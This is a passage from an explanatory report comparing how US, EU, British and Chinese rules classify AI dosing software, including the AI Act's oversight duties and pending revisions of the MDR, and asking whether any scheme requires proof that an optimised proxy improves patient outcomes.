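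Regulators from the United States, the EU, Britain, China and other countries coordinate their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). A framework it published in 2014 sorts software by the patient's situation and by what the software's output is for. The output can treat or diagnose directly, "drive" care (for example, by helping a doctor use a medicine safely) or "inform" care, which means that it will not trigger any immediate action.

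The table shows the IMDRF's category, from I (lowest) to IV, followed by the class that the European guidance matches to it.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV, EU class III | III, EU class IIb | II, EU class IIa |
| Serious | III, EU class IIb | II, EU class IIa | I, EU class IIa |
| Not serious | II, EU class IIa | I, EU class IIa | I, EU class IIa |

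COCIR points out that European classes follow the purpose the manufacturer states, so a company could write "inform" where "drive" would be more accurate. Suppose a sepsis program recommends 0.2 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The table puts it in class IIb because it drives care in a critical situation. If the manufacturer instead says the program presents doses for a doctor to consider, it could argue for class IIa, although a doctor might use the program the same way under either description.

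### The same four products in Europe

| Product | United States | European Union | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller | Class II, usually through a 510(k) | Class III under Rule 22 | Europe has closer review and normally expects a study in patients |
| Sepsis dosing advice for doctors | Device, probably De Novo or premarket approval | Class III on the wording of Rule 11, or IIb under the guidance | Small, since both treat it as a higher-risk device |
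| App that gives patients an insulin dose | Class II, through a 510(k) if a predicate exists | Class IIb or III under Rule 11 | Europe requires a clinical evaluation, while the FDA cleared one app without a clinical study |
| Wellness coach that raises a sleep score | Usually outside FDA oversight | Usually not a medical device | Little |

The insulin app's class depends on the worst harm a regulator thinks a wrong dose could cause. Severe hypoglycaemia can kill, which suggests class III, but a regulator might accept IIb for an app that adjusts a slow-acting insulin within limits set by a doctor. In either class, the manufacturer has to evaluate clinical evidence, but this can come from published studies or from an equivalent device, so a new trial is not always necessary.

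The largest difference between the two systems, which the table does not show, is that the MDR has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision-support software. The monthly epoetin advice that might escape regulation in the United States would be at least class IIa under the MDR, and a notified body would be involved in assessing it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it, and Simmons & Simmons expects this to include most AI devices (*EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, 2026). The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A pump with a neural network would therefore be covered, while one with a simple PID formula probably would not, even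 if both controlled glucose equally well.

Three of the duties matter most for dosing software. The first is to manage risk throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must identify foreseeable health risks, reduce them, test the result and update the analysis with data from actual use. The MDR already requires much of this.

The second duty is to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the patients, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Developers must also check for biases and set out their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers of the American software that used medical costs to represent patients' need for care would have had to state that assumption. A reviewer could then have challenged it more easily, although stating the assumption would not have shown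 that it was true.

The third duty is human oversight. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise a malfunction, override the output and stop the system. The manufacturer must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. These measures help against an obviously dangerous dose, but much less when the error is subtle or when the system has reached its target and the target itself is harmful.

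None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, but the EU has postponed them to August 2, 2028 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Device companies had hoped for more than a delay. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into the MDR, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both laws and prevailed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a more limited concession, under which the Commission can reduce AI Act duties where the MDR already has similar requirements. Machinery, by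 contrast, got a full exemption.

### The proposal to revise the MDR

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on December 16, 2025, would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. It would also rewrite Rule 11.

The new Rule 11 would put the IMDRF categories into the law itself. Software would start in class I and move up according to the patient's situation and whether the software drives or informs care. If the Commission's text works as apparently intended, the classes would match the table above, except that software that only drives or informs care in a non-serious situation would fall from class IIa to class I. Its manufacturer could then certify it without a notified body. Sepsis advice would stay in class IIb if it drives care.

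COCIR doubts that the text would work this way. One clause puts software for any "non-serious situation" in class IIa, and the strictest applicable clause always counts, so no software would be left in class I. Read just as literally, another clause puts software for a critical situation in class III. This could override the later clause that puts software in class IIb if it only drives care in such a situation.

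COCIR's alternative depends on whether a health professional oversees the output. Software for a critical situation would be in class III without oversight and class IIa with it, so sepsis advice that the current rule puts in class III could drop two classes. COCIR's criterion is reasonable because authorities can check whether a professional reviews each output more easily than they can decide whether software "drives" care. But a drop of two classes is too generous, because doctors in the simulated intensive care study failed to stop some unsafe recommendations.

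The proposal would also weaken some outside checks. For classes IIa and IIb, a notified body might examine the technical file of only one representative device from a company's whole portfolio. Manufacturers could rely more on evidence gathered without patients, including computer simulation. Simulation is reasonable for early tests of insulin controllers, but sepsis simulators are too unreliable to support a learned treatment policy.

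The current Rule 11 still applies, because the proposal has not become law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament is due to vote between December 14 and 17, after which it can begin negotiations with the Council. The Council of the European Union (2026) reported in the summer that governments supported the proposal's aims but needed to do more work on the text.

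The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for medical AI and have the Commission write rules specifically for these devices. It also wants rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. If the AI Act's duties stop applying before the new rules are ready, no specific rule would require developers to state what their training data are supposed to represent.

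### Britain

Great Britain left the EU's system before the MDR fully applied, and its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older European directives. The regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11 or Rule 22. Software that recommends a dose to a doctor can therefore fall in class I, where the manufacturer certifies it without outside review. An automated insulin pump would normally be in class IIb, because it delivers a medicine in a potentially hazardous way. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, so the same pump is in class III there.

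The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been working on new rules for software since 2021. In 2022 the government said it intended to base the classes on the IMDRF categories, which would move much of the software now in class I to a higher class. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that an MHRA survey on the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which cover requirements before sale, closed on June 19. The law firm sees a shift towards more flexible rules and more emphasis on monitoring products in use.

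Since 2024, the MHRA has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work with the regulator to find out what evidence they should provide for a few new AI products and where existing rules do not fit those products. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on how to regulate AI in healthcare. Neither the programme nor the commission changes the class of any product. The Airlock would be a good place to work out how hospitals could pool data on deaths and other outcomes among patients treated using dosing software.

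### China

China has three classes, with class III the highest. In 2021 the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) issued a guideline for AI software that works with data from medical devices. The class depends on what the software does and whether its algorithm is already established in medicine.

Under China's guideline, software with a new algorithm is in class III if it assists with decisions, for example by identifying the nature of a lesion, advising on medication or drawing up a treatment plan. It is in class II if it only processes or measures data to give doctors information for reference. If regulators already consider the algorithm safe and effective, the product gets the class listed for its type in China's general catalogue of devices.

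The important distinction in China is therefore between software that measures and software that advises or decides. A new sepsis program would be in class III even if a doctor approved every dose. Software that gave a specialist a ranked list of epoetin doses might be exempt in the United States, in class IIa in the EU and in class III in China. China's approach is the most cautious of the three for new algorithms, and its regulators don't have to judge how carefully a doctor will review the advice.

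Under the guideline, however, software that works only with other information, such as patients' own accounts of their symptoms, is not a medical device. A language model that gives advice based on a conversation could therefore fall outside these classes, although its mistakes could be just as dangerous.

### Does any scheme require proof that the proxy tracks health?

None of these schemes requires a manufacturer to prove that improving the proxy with its product also improves the clinical outcome. The MDR comes closest, because its Annex XIV requires a clinical evaluation plan that describes the "intended clinical benefits to patients with relevant and specified clinical outcome parameters".

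The MDR defines clinical benefit more loosely than that wording suggests, so a company may not need evidence about outcomes such as death or stroke. The benefit can be an effect on a person's health that matters to the patient, or "a positive impact on patient management". A company could argue that keeping glucose in range for three more hours a day is better management, whether or not patients have fewer complications. The MDR also requires the main endpoint of a clinical investigation to be clinically relevant, and HbA1c would usually qualify.

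The IMDRF's 2017 guidance on evaluating software includes a test called valid clinical association, which requires the manufacturer to show that the software's output is associated with the condition it is meant to address. This test would exclude a measure with no link to the disease, but the premature heartbeats in the CAST trial would have passed it. An association is much weaker evidence than proof that changing the measure helps.

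Chinese and British classes, like American ones, do not depend on the quality of the proxy. A higher class gives a reviewer more opportunity to question the proxy, but the reviewer still has to choose to do so. European notified bodies could question it under the present law. If a company sold software to keep intensive care patients' blood glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL, a notified body could ask the company to name survival as one of the outcome parameters in its plan, and to explain why the results of the NICE-SUGAR and TGC-Fast trials do not count against that target.
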